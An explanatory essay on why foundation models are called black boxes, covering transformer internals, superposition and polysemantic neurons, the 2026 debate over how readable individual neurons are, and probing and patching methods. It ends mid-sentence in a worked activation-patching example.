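# The Black-Box Problem in Foundation Models and the Reliance on Behavioural Benchmarks

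## What it means to call a foundation model a black box

A foundation model is a large neural network, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that developers train on broad data and then use or adapt for many different tasks. Engineers who run such a model on their own machines can record every number it computes between a question and an answer, but they usually cannot tell from those numbers how it arrived at the answer. People call the model a black box because they can observe what goes in and what comes out but do not understand how one leads to the other.

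Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They chose "foundation" because such a model is an unfinished base on which other people build. They expected these models to be hard to understand because their behaviour is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". Their example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model with 175 billion adjustable numbers. It could perform a new task described in its prompt, although nobody had specifically trained it to do so or expected that it would. Foundation models also exist for images and proteins, but most of the debate about understanding and reasoning concerns language models.

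### From text to a prediction

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights, which start out random. Software splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The text already contains the right answer, so no person has to label anything, which is why this is called "self-supervised" learning. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually followed, or about 0.7 if that probability was 50% and about 4.6 if it was 1%. The training program calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the penalty, moves every weight slightly in its direction, and repeats.

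People "specify how models learn, but not what they learn", as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, the smaller of which has about 7 billion weights. They trained it on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code, then on another 100 billion with more mathematics, code and question answering. They later trained versions of it to follow instructions or to reason in writing. No programmer at any stage writes the network's procedure for parsing a sentence or adding two numbers.

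Once training ends, the weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, but the activations change. Activations are the numbers that the network computes while it processes an input. Nearly all language models compute them with an architecture called the transformer.

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. One part, attention, moves information between positions. For each token, it assigns a weight to every earlier token and mixes in their contents according to those weights, so the vector for "it" can pick up information from the noun that "it" refers to. The other part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of units, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to them, and shrinks the result back to the original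 length.

Neither part overwrites the vector. Each takes the current vector as input and adds something to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the vector after layer 18 is

x₁₈ = x₁₇ + a₁₈ + m₁₈

where a₁₈ is what attention adds and m₁₈ is what the MLP adds after it. In a model with 32 layers, the final vector is therefore the starting vector plus 64 additions. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the last position into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. A program picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the whole thing again for the next.

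Every step of the computation is ordinary arithmetic and can be inspected. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, a 2026 comparison of several open models, lists the smaller Olmo 3 as having 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, perhaps two pages of text, the layer outputs alone contain about 131 million values (32 × 4,096 × 1,000). At two bytes each, they take up about 260 megabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The attention weights add roughly another half a billion numbers (32 layers, 32 attention heads per layer, and about 500,000 pairs of tokens per head).

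Ettinger and colleagues released this model's weights, training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, so its numbers are available. The numbers are still hard to interpret because they have no labels and one number need not represent one property. A network may store many properties in overlapping directions (superposition).

### Which kind of opacity

"Black box" covers several problems that call for different remedies. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three of them in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016). The first is secrecy, when a company or government keeps its system to itself. The second is lack of expertise, because most people affected by an algorithm cannot read code. The third is a mismatch between computation in very many dimensions and the kind of explanation people can follow. Publication can fix the first and education the second, but neither does much about the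 mismatch. Many leading developers keep their weights closed, so outsiders face secrecy as well, but with Olmo 3 the mismatch remains even though secrecy is gone and the people examining the model are the ones who built it.

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, describes a similar problem in computer simulations that run far too many steps for anyone to check. Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly those that bear on whether and why to accept the result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, applies the idea to current language models, arguing that neither users nor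 engineers can survey the steps to an output as it is produced, and that it is not obvious that they could always do so afterwards.

The definition does not make clear which elements are relevant. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) presents this as a dilemma. If the elements are large chunks of the computation, a scientist can easily know them, so the process is not opaque. If they are single additions and multiplications, there are too many to know, but it is doubtful that each of them matters. The same dilemma applies to a transformer. It is easy to know that layer 18 added a vector, but neither that fact nor a log of every multiplication explains the model's behaviour.

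Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know *and to understand* why its outcomes arise. This seems the better definition for foundation models because it focuses on understanding rather than the number of steps. Humphreys quotes a similar point from the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water. Its owner would have "a mountain of computer tape" but no way to recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Similarly, an expert with full access to the 131 million activations can still lack a description at the right level to explain why the model gave one answer and not another. This kind of opacity makes claims about a model's understanding or reasoning hard to settle.

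In a comment on Schliesser's essay, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran objected that people have always relied on experts whose thinking they cannot inspect. Schliesser agreed that the opacity is of the same kind. The comparison is fair but incomplete. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers can read and change the internal states of an artificial network far more easily than those of a brain.

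### Outputs and internals as evidence

Cognition here means the representations a system forms and the processes it runs on them. Using the word this way does not imply that the system is conscious. Saying that a model "understands" a story or "reasons" about a proof is a claim about its cognition, and evidence for such a claim can come from two sources.

Most researchers study a model's outputs, usually with a behavioural benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring only what the model produces. They can also look inside the network for the mechanism, meaning the parts and steps that produce a given behaviour. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of evidence from inside the network. Researchers may show that activations encode some piece of information, or they may show that the network uses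 it, by changing the activations and watching the answer change. Only evidence of use ties the information to the behaviour. For every capacity the textbook reviews, from linguistic understanding to self-knowledge, most of the evidence comes from outputs.

Suppose a model correctly adds any two whole numbers from 1 to 100. It may have learned a procedure for addition, but there are only 10,000 such problems, and a network with billions of weights could also have stored the answers as a table. We can't tell which from its correct answers, because they would be the same in both cases.

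A tester with access only to outputs can still make progress by using longer numbers. There are nearly 10⁴⁰ pairs of twenty-digit numbers, so no table could hold more than a tiny fraction of them. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading models of 2025 in this way and found that all of them did worse as the numbers grew. Two types of mistake accounted for 87.9% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those of GPT-5 and 92.4% of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either the model had misaligned the numbers, or it had got a borderline carry wrong, carrying a 1 when the digits summed to 9 or failing to carry when they summed to 10. The carry errors were largely consistent with each borderline column having the same independent risk of error p, so that the model answers a problem with n such columns correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With a risk of 1% and twenty borderline columns, that probability is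 about 82%.

A plain lookup table would not concentrate its errors in this way, so the outputs are evidence against one. They are consistent with a column-by-column procedure that has an unreliable step. But a network that estimated the rough size of the sum, without ever carrying a digit, might also make mistakes where a total is on the boundary between 9 and 10. Error patterns therefore narrow down the possible mechanisms but do not identify which one the network uses.

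*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) examines the internal computation that Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with downloadable weights, uses to answer questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The evidence suggests that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in a sum, and that later layers turn 14 into February. Earlier work had shown that the activations for months form a circle, so the natural guess was that the model moves six steps round it. Both methods give the same correct answer, so the answer alone could not show which one the model used.

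The researchers tested this by running two prompts and copying part of the activations from one into the other. When they copied from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, about as reliably as it answered ordinary questions about months. When they copied from the August question into an unrelated sum, the model tended to output 14 or 114, and never a month. They traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP, and found that the model used the same 28 for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. The neurons fall into groups that work rather like dials with different cycle lengths. A dial that repeats every 10 tracks the last digit, one that repeats every 2 tracks whether the number is odd or even, and several readings together identify the number.

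This kind of evidence can also correct how a score is interpreted. Llama-3.1-8B got some month questions wrong, such as "twenty months after October". When Feucht and colleagues copied the activations from these questions into an addition problem, the model gave the correct total (30 in this example, since October is month 10) in 63% of trials. A benchmark would rightly mark the original answers wrong, but in many cases the model had added correctly and then failed to convert the total back to a month.

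*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that a general mechanism for addition of this sort is a reason to trust the model on sums nobody has tested, provided that the mechanism keeps controlling the output. It also warns against speaking of "the" addition circuit, since the model divides the work among parallel computations that are each ambiguous alone. Feucht and colleagues had to amplify the dial signals tenfold to steer the model's answers, which suggests that these signals may be only part of how the model adds.

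Carrying raises a harder objection. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that no study of addition has yet found something inside a model that researchers can change so that both the digits and the resulting carry come out right, with the rest of the calculation intact. Most studies do not use problems with carries at all. The circuits found so far might therefore be incidental to what the model does. The copying experiments make that hard to believe for small sums in Llama-3.1-8B, because they show that something in layer 18 adds and that the answer depends on it. It is still an open question whether any language model's activations contain the procedure that a child learns at school, with a carry that passes from column to column.

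## How networks store concepts, and whether single neurons can be read

Activations have no labels, so researchers must first decide which ones to interpret together. The simplest arrangement would be one neuron per concept. A neuron for Paris, for example, would be active when the text is about Paris and near zero otherwise. In a distributed representation, a concept instead corresponds to a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. By 2023, much of the field believed that language models' representations were so distributed that single neurons were hardly worth interpreting. Several groups challenged that belief in 2026.

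### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input or the task that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "the subject of this sentence is plural". Researchers often assume that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. If f₁, f₂ and so on are directions (vectors of length 1), and c₁, c₂ and so on are the strengths of the features, then the activation vector is

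v = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₙfₙ

We can measure the strength of feature 1 by taking the dot product of v and f₁, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If all the directions are at right angles to each other, the other features contribute nothing to this sum and the answer is exactly c₁. But a space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 such directions, and a language model presumably has to represent many more properties than that.

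Some properties do not fit the scheme. The circle of months in Llama-3.1-8B takes up two dimensions, so no single direction gives the month.

Each neuron is one axis of the space, so reading neurons one at a time works only if the features line up with the axes.

### Polysemantic neurons

The best-known apparent exception to the one-concept rule is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, that responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* used the same neuron as an example and reported that neurons in a small language model were also active in unrelated contexts. Someone who sees a neuron like this activate can't tell whether the network has detected a cat or a car, and switching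 the neuron off may disrupt the detection of both.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two terms, which people often use interchangeably. Superposition leads to polysemantic neurons because, if a network has more features than neurons, some neurons must correspond to more than one feature. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two neurons could represent one feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71) and another in the direction (0.71, −0.71). These directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other, yet both neurons respond to both features. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would align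 each axis with a single feature.

Something similar may be true of AlexNet, another early image network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared its neurons with principal components, which are perpendicular directions chosen to capture as much of the variation in the activations as possible. Explanations based on the principal components were more complete and easier for people to understand. Because there are never more principal components than dimensions, this result shows that the neurons were the wrong axes, but not that the network had more concepts to store than dimensions. *What are polysemantic neurons* explains that polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident, when the random initial weights happen to place two features on the same neuron.

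The remedy depends on the cause. If the axes are merely rotated, a researcher needs to find the right rotation, but if the network stores more features than it has dimensions, no rotation will separate them all.

### Three features in two dimensions

A small example shows what superposition costs. Place three features in a plane at 120 degrees to one another:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

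Each pair has a dot product of −0.5. Suppose only feature 1 is active, with strength 1. The activation vector is then f₁, and the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If the network sets negative numbers to zero, as a common nonlinear function does, the result is 1, 0, 0. Two dimensions can therefore store three features without error when only one is active, but errors appear when more than one is active.

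| Strengths stored | Readouts | After cutting off negatives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With two equally strong features, the right pair survives but both strengths come out at half their true value. A feature less than half as strong as its partner disappears, and three equal features cancel completely. (A cleverer calculation could do better. Subtracting the lowest readout from all three and multiplying by two thirds gives the right answer whenever at least one feature is absent, but the network would need extra steps to do that.)

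How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. If three features are each active 5% of the time, independently of one another, two or more are active at once 0.7% of the time (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³). If each is active half the time, this rises to 50%. Superposition therefore works well for rare features but very poorly for common ones.

The tradeoff improves in larger spaces because random directions overlap less. The dot product of two random unit vectors is typically about one over the square root of the number of dimensions, which is 1/64, or 0.016, in 4,096 dimensions. Drawing 100,000 directions at random would produce, on average, only about one pair out of five billion with an overlap above 0.1. But small overlaps add up. If 100 other features are active at full strength, they typically shift a readout by about 10/64, or 0.16, and with 4,096 of them the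 noise is as large as the signal.

Elhage and colleagues, at Anthropic and Harvard, showed in 2022 that small networks learn arrangements of this kind by themselves. They trained toy models on artificial features and found that the models abruptly began to store extra features in superposition when the features were sparse (rarely active). The directions formed regular geometric shapes like the triangle above. This established that superposition can occur and when it is useful, but not how much of it occurs in a large language model.

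### The low scores of 2023

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues looked for superposition in real language models. They used probes, small classifiers that predict some property from activations, and limited each probe to a few neurons. They found clear examples of both single-meaning neurons and superposition.

Other studies that year found neurons much harder to interpret. Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, had a rater score how interpretable the neurons of a one-layer language model were, on a scale up to 14. As Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Cammarata had started a project at OpenAI in which GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron in GPT-2 XL, then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations. By the most generous measure, this worked for 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons,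 or 1.7%.

Many researchers stopped trying to read neurons directly and turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, wrote in the company's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the field's most important open problem.

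### How few neurons matter at a time

The first big challenge of 2026 came in January, when Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used a grammar test to compare neurons with sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B. The model should prefer "does" to "do" after "The athlete that the managers like", and "do" to "does" after "The athletes that the managers like". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the preference. They then kept the top-ranked neurons, fixed all the others at their average values, and tested the model on 40 new pairs.

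Their measure of success, which they call faithfulness, is

faithfulness = (m_kept − m_none) / (m_all − m_none)

Here m is the gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong verb. The subscripts show whether only the chosen neurons, no neurons or all neurons are working normally. A value of 1 means that the chosen neurons alone produce the same gap as the full model. The researchers also ran the opposite test, disabling only the chosen neurons, which should bring the score down to 0. About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both tests, which is about as few as the sparse autoencoder needed. The model has roughly 459,000 neurons at each position in the text.

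Earlier comparisons had favoured sparse autoencoders partly because researchers measured the MLP's output rather than the neurons inside it. Measuring the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes features more likely to line up with neurons. The MLP's output has no such favoured axes. A better method of estimating each neuron's contribution closed the rest of the gap.

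They also studied two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Small sets of neurons handled the step from city to state, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

However, a small circuit can still be hard to read. Two hundred neurons may control verb agreement in these sentences while each does something quite different in other contexts. The test is also narrow, because the gap between "does" and "do" doesn't measure how the model establishes that a verb should come next.

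In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues reported a broader test in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small MLPs called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. For every token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero. The model's average prediction penalty rose by only 2.9%.

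A group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) soon checked how far this result generalises. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, they point out that Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts but removed none from another expert that runs on every token. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. The group also found that ranking all the neurons together would lower the share to 12% for the same 2.9% rise.

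They then applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families that don't use a mixture of experts, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1. Someone tracing every neuron that mattered for one token would therefore have far more to examine in the largest Gemma 3 model than in the smallest.

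Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look more selective than they are, because the router sends similar tokens to the same expert and each neuron there receives only those tokens. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering program instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

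### What counts as one job

An essay published in October 2026 by Cammarata, who now works at the start-up Goodfire, caused most of the public argument. He helped establish the older view but now thinks that he and others misread the evidence for it. He estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main function, often with minor related ones. Around 7% have two related functions, and he cannot yet explain the remaining 2–4%.

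The word "pole" comes from how neurons work in the Qwen and Llama models. Each neuron compares the incoming vector x with two learned vectors, g and u, and multiplies the results:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps negative ones to small values, so the first factor acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the second factor determines whether the activation a is positive or negative. The neuron then adds a times a fixed vector w to the residual stream, so it can push the stream towards w or towards −w. Cammarata counts these two poles separately. A neuron with one role at each pole might look polysemantic to someone who treated them as one.

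His reinterpretation starts with the cat-and-car neuron, which he now says responds to a V shape. According to a Chinese digest of the essay, Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, fox faces and V-shaped jets of water from fireboats also activate it, while round things such as balls and wheels suppress it. The old reading relied on images that a program had adjusted to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. The training set contained so many cats and dogs that these images picked up whiskers and fur, which made the neuron seem to respond to animals.

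Cammarata also withdraws the example that he, Olah and colleagues used to introduce superposition in 2020. A car feature in InceptionV1 appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if stored there for later layers to recover. He now finds that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of the right form. He also retrained the network with later design improvements meant to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the retrained version, which had the same size and training data. This is good evidence that lack of room was not the main reason this network's neurons were hard to interpret.

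For language models, he proposes that most apparent polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect new things during training that are related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The things that share a neuron would then be related, even if the relation is hard to see at the end of training.

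Almost any two things can be connected by a chain of reasonable steps, so the theory that neurons spread step by step from one concept to another needs an independent check. Leiphone gives the example of a neuron that might start with yellow rapeseed flowers and end up responding to broccoli, by way of yellow objects, round objects and dogs in flower fields. Cammarata can test the theory by saving copies of a network during training and watching how a neuron changes. He reports that the hardest neurons to interpret, among those he followed in the original InceptionV1 architecture, did spread to neighbouring concepts.

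He also tried to force superposition. Leiphone reports that he cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten remained readable but covered more. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten that had each detected curves at a different angle. This counts against the idea that a network with too few neurons will always mix unrelated things. But it may not tell us much about language. Curves at different angles often appear in the same picture, and in the three-feature example superposition works badly for features that are often active together. A language model's features for the *Titanic* and for a Python keyword are rarely active together, so they are better candidates for sharing neurons.

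Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure also depends on how weak an activation one counts. One neuron in his essay responds most strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Suppose its activation were 10 for the *Titanic*, 3 for voyages in general and 1 for steam engines. Someone who ignored everything below half the maximum would find one concept, while someone who counted everything from a tenth upwards would find three, though they might decide that all three belonged to a single concept. Looking only at strong activations in small samples, Cammarata estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. He warns against treating any single score as precise, and says he included a number partly because early readers felt lost without one.

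Other researchers still find it useful to separate a neuron's meanings. *NeuronScope* (January 2026) treats many neurons as polysemantic and uses a team of language-model agents to separate and describe their meanings. In three open models, its explanations matched the neurons' activations better than explanations written in a single pass. Cammarata could reply that the separate meanings are related offshoots. His audit and *NeuronScope* may differ more over what counts as one meaning than over what the neurons do.

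The rise from 1.7% in 2023 to 90% in 2026 does not measure progress on a single scale, because the models, tools and questions were different. In 2023 an explanation counted only if it predicted the neuron's activations well enough. An auditor's judgement that a neuron has one main job is a less demanding test.

### Whether the descriptions predict anything

Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, ran tests closer to those of 2023. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and grouped its activations into "modes" on that basis. They largely set aside whether the texts that activate a neuron are about the same subject. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the rest. They agree that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as one for Colorado that has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

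Research agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and the team tested the descriptions in several ways. A judge model given only the description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is encouraging, but random text is an easy comparison. A vague description such as "ships" would work well for distinguishing passages about the *Titanic* from random web text, but much less well for distinguishing them from passages about the *Lusitania*.

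In a harder test, the researchers switched the neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then fed in activations that the judge had guessed token by token from the neuron's description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. That figure applies only to the range where the neuron is strongly active, although Tigges and colleagues also found that neurons exert most of their influence in their top and bottom 3% of activations. Finally, the agents used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token sample, which would have been hard to do if the descriptions were merely plausible.

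### Inputs and outputs

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, suggest that researchers have paid too much attention to what makes a neuron fire and too little to what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John" to the output. The neuron looks polysemantic if one considers only the texts that activate it, and an automated description of those texts does not mention the name.

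Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled across neurons. They also moved outputs from one layer to another and found that the vector a neuron adds keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Earlier researchers had worried that the network changed its coordinates from layer to layer.

The 1% figure is a share of sampled cases, not of neurons, so it does not confirm Cammarata's 90%. Both results are also compatible with considerable polysemanticity. For example, someone monitoring the "John" neuron would still not know whether the model was dealing with the Bible or with hacking. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually not as well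 as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Untested text, untested models and who did the testing

All these results depend on the text that researchers ran through the models. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), cited by Shone and Dunlap, found that the apparent meaning of a neuron changed from one dataset to another. A neuron may seem to respond to only one concept because the sample contained no examples of the second.

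*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, LessWrong, 2026) argues that ordinary text is the least informative place to test interpretability methods, because people want to look inside models largely to foresee surprising behaviour. The post proposes testing the methods on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, on gibberish, on prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards, and on the documents that developers use to shape a model's character. It also suggests judging an explanation by whether it helps us predict what the model will do better than reading the prompt would. A *Titanic* neuron that activates on an article about the *Titanic* fails this test, because anyone reading the article already knows its subject.

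The evidence is also limited to models with downloadable weights. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of weights, including Kimi K3, so size alone does not seem to be an obstacle. But outsiders do not know the architectures of the leading closed models, as testingthewaters notes, so they cannot say whether the neurons in those models are equally readable. Cammarata's account of InceptionV1 gives some reason for caution, since changes in architecture determined whether its last layer was legible.

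Goodfire also sells interpretability work, so it stands to gain if people believe networks are readable. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company (*OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*) and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work (*The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*). Anthropic, where Shone and Dunlap did their research, backs Goodfire. Arora and colleagues work at the research organisation Transluce and at Stanford University. inneratom-ai date Transluce's first results on neuron circuits to November 2025, eleven months before Cammarata's essay.

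The models in these studies are public, so others can repeat the work, as inneratom-ai did for sparsity. The group plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure but had not published one by late November. Until somebody outside Goodfire publishes one, the figure is an informed estimate by a researcher who has looked at many neurons. The sparsity results and the prediction tests are better supported.

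### What legible neurons would leave unread

Even by Cammarata's figures, much of Qwen3-32B is still not understood. The model has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, which at two poles per neuron makes about 3.3 million poles. If 2–4% of those have no clear interpretation, between 65,000 and 130,000 remain unexplained. Nobody knows whether these are unimportant or contribute to some of the model's more unusual abilities.

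Even a complete list of what each neuron represents would leave out attention, so it would not explain why the model drew information from one earlier name in a story and not another.

The larger problem is how neurons work together. The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found for addition are fairly easy to describe one by one, but none of them gives the sum alone. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question.

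This helps explain why experts reacted so differently to the same essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, collects several reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch that did not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but thought it did not significantly change the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings.

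Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because Hilton is estimating how much of the model's working people can explain, while Cammarata is estimating how many of its parts have a recognisable main job. Similarly, a person could know nine in ten words on a page of a foreign language and still not follow the argument. To find out whether a model works out an answer or recalls it, researchers have to trace how the parts combine on a particular question, then change those parts to check the explanation.

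## How researchers read a network's internals, and how the readings go wrong

Researchers have several tools for interpreting a model's activations to learn how it reached an answer. Depending on the tool, they get a yes-or-no answer about whether a property is present, a measured effect on the output, a list of features or a paragraph of English. Any of these results can look convincing even when there is nothing to find.

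Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare the danger to a demonstration from brain imaging in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran what was then a standard analysis. Parts of the fish's brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested many small regions separately without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 10,000 tests on pure noise produce about 500 false positives.

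The nearest equivalent for language models is a network with random weights. It has learned nothing, so any sophisticated concept that seems to appear in it must come from the text, the architecture or the tool. Méloux and colleagues point out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even experiments that change the activations can all produce plausible explanations of random networks.

### Probes

Suppose a researcher wants to use a probe, or small classifier, to find out whether layer 10 of a model represents the number of a sentence's subject. She runs a few thousand sentences through the model, saves the activation vector h just before each verb, and labels each sentence singular or plural. A program then fits the formula

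p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

where p is the estimated probability that the subject is plural. The vector w has one learned weight for each entry of h, and b is a learned constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), squeezes any number z into the range from 0 to 1, so a total of 2 becomes 0.88 and a total of −1 becomes 0.27. In effect, the program looks for a direction in activation space that separates the plural sentences from the singular ones. The language model's own weights stay fixed throughout.

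If the probe gives the right answer for 95% of new sentences, layer 10 contains the information in a form that a simple formula can extract. Barez and colleagues describe how such research flourished between 2016 and 2019, when people trained probes for syntactic categories, semantic roles, sentence length and much else.

A high score can be misleading because the probe may have learned the task itself. Nearly every activation vector contains information about which word the model is reading, so a large enough probe for parts of speech could memorise that "table" is usually a noun. Its score would then not show that the network represents grammar. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. They gave each word an arbitrary label, so that every "table" might be in class 7 and every "run" in class 3, and trained the same kind of probe to predict the labels.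 The network could not have learned these labels in training, so a good score on them reflects memorisation by the probe.

They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. Suppose a large probe gets 97% on real parts of speech and 92% on the arbitrary labels, while a simple one gets 96% and 70%. The simple probe has the lower raw score but is much better evidence about the network, because its selectivity is 26 points and the large probe's is only 5.

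Control tasks don't catch every problem. If most of the false statements in a training set contain the word "not", a probe trained to detect truth may detect negation instead. This error will show up only on a test set that lacks the correlation between negation and falsehood.

Even an ideal probe shows only that the information is there, and the network may not use it. Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2021 that models can encode linguistic properties that their task does not require. Elazar and colleagues tested for use in the same year by removing the information. If w has length 1, the subtraction

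h′ = h − (w · h)w

deletes everything the vector says along the probe's direction. They repeated this with new probes until none could recover the property, then measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. How well a probe could read a property turned out to be a poor guide to how much the model relied on it.

A failed probe is also only weak evidence that the information is absent. Suppose a model stored the months only as twelve evenly spaced points around a circle. The activations would identify each month exactly, but a linear probe could not separate the odd-numbered months from the even-numbered ones, because they alternate around the circle.

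### Ablation and patching

Interventions directly test whether a network uses particular internal information to produce its answer. In an ablation, researchers replace the output of some part of the network with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, and see how the answer changes. In activation patching, which Feucht and colleagues used to study month arithmetic, researchers copy activations from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another.

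Here is an invented example. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a model gives "Paris" a score 4 points higher than "Rome". These are the scores that the model converts into probabilities, and a gap of 4 makes Paris about 55 times as likely as Rome. With "The Colosseum is in the city of", the gap is −3, so Rome is about 20 times as likely as Paris. A researcher now runs the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrites the output of one layer at the landmark's name with the numbers she saved from the Eiffel Tower prompt. The gap becomes +2. The share of the effect that the patch restores is

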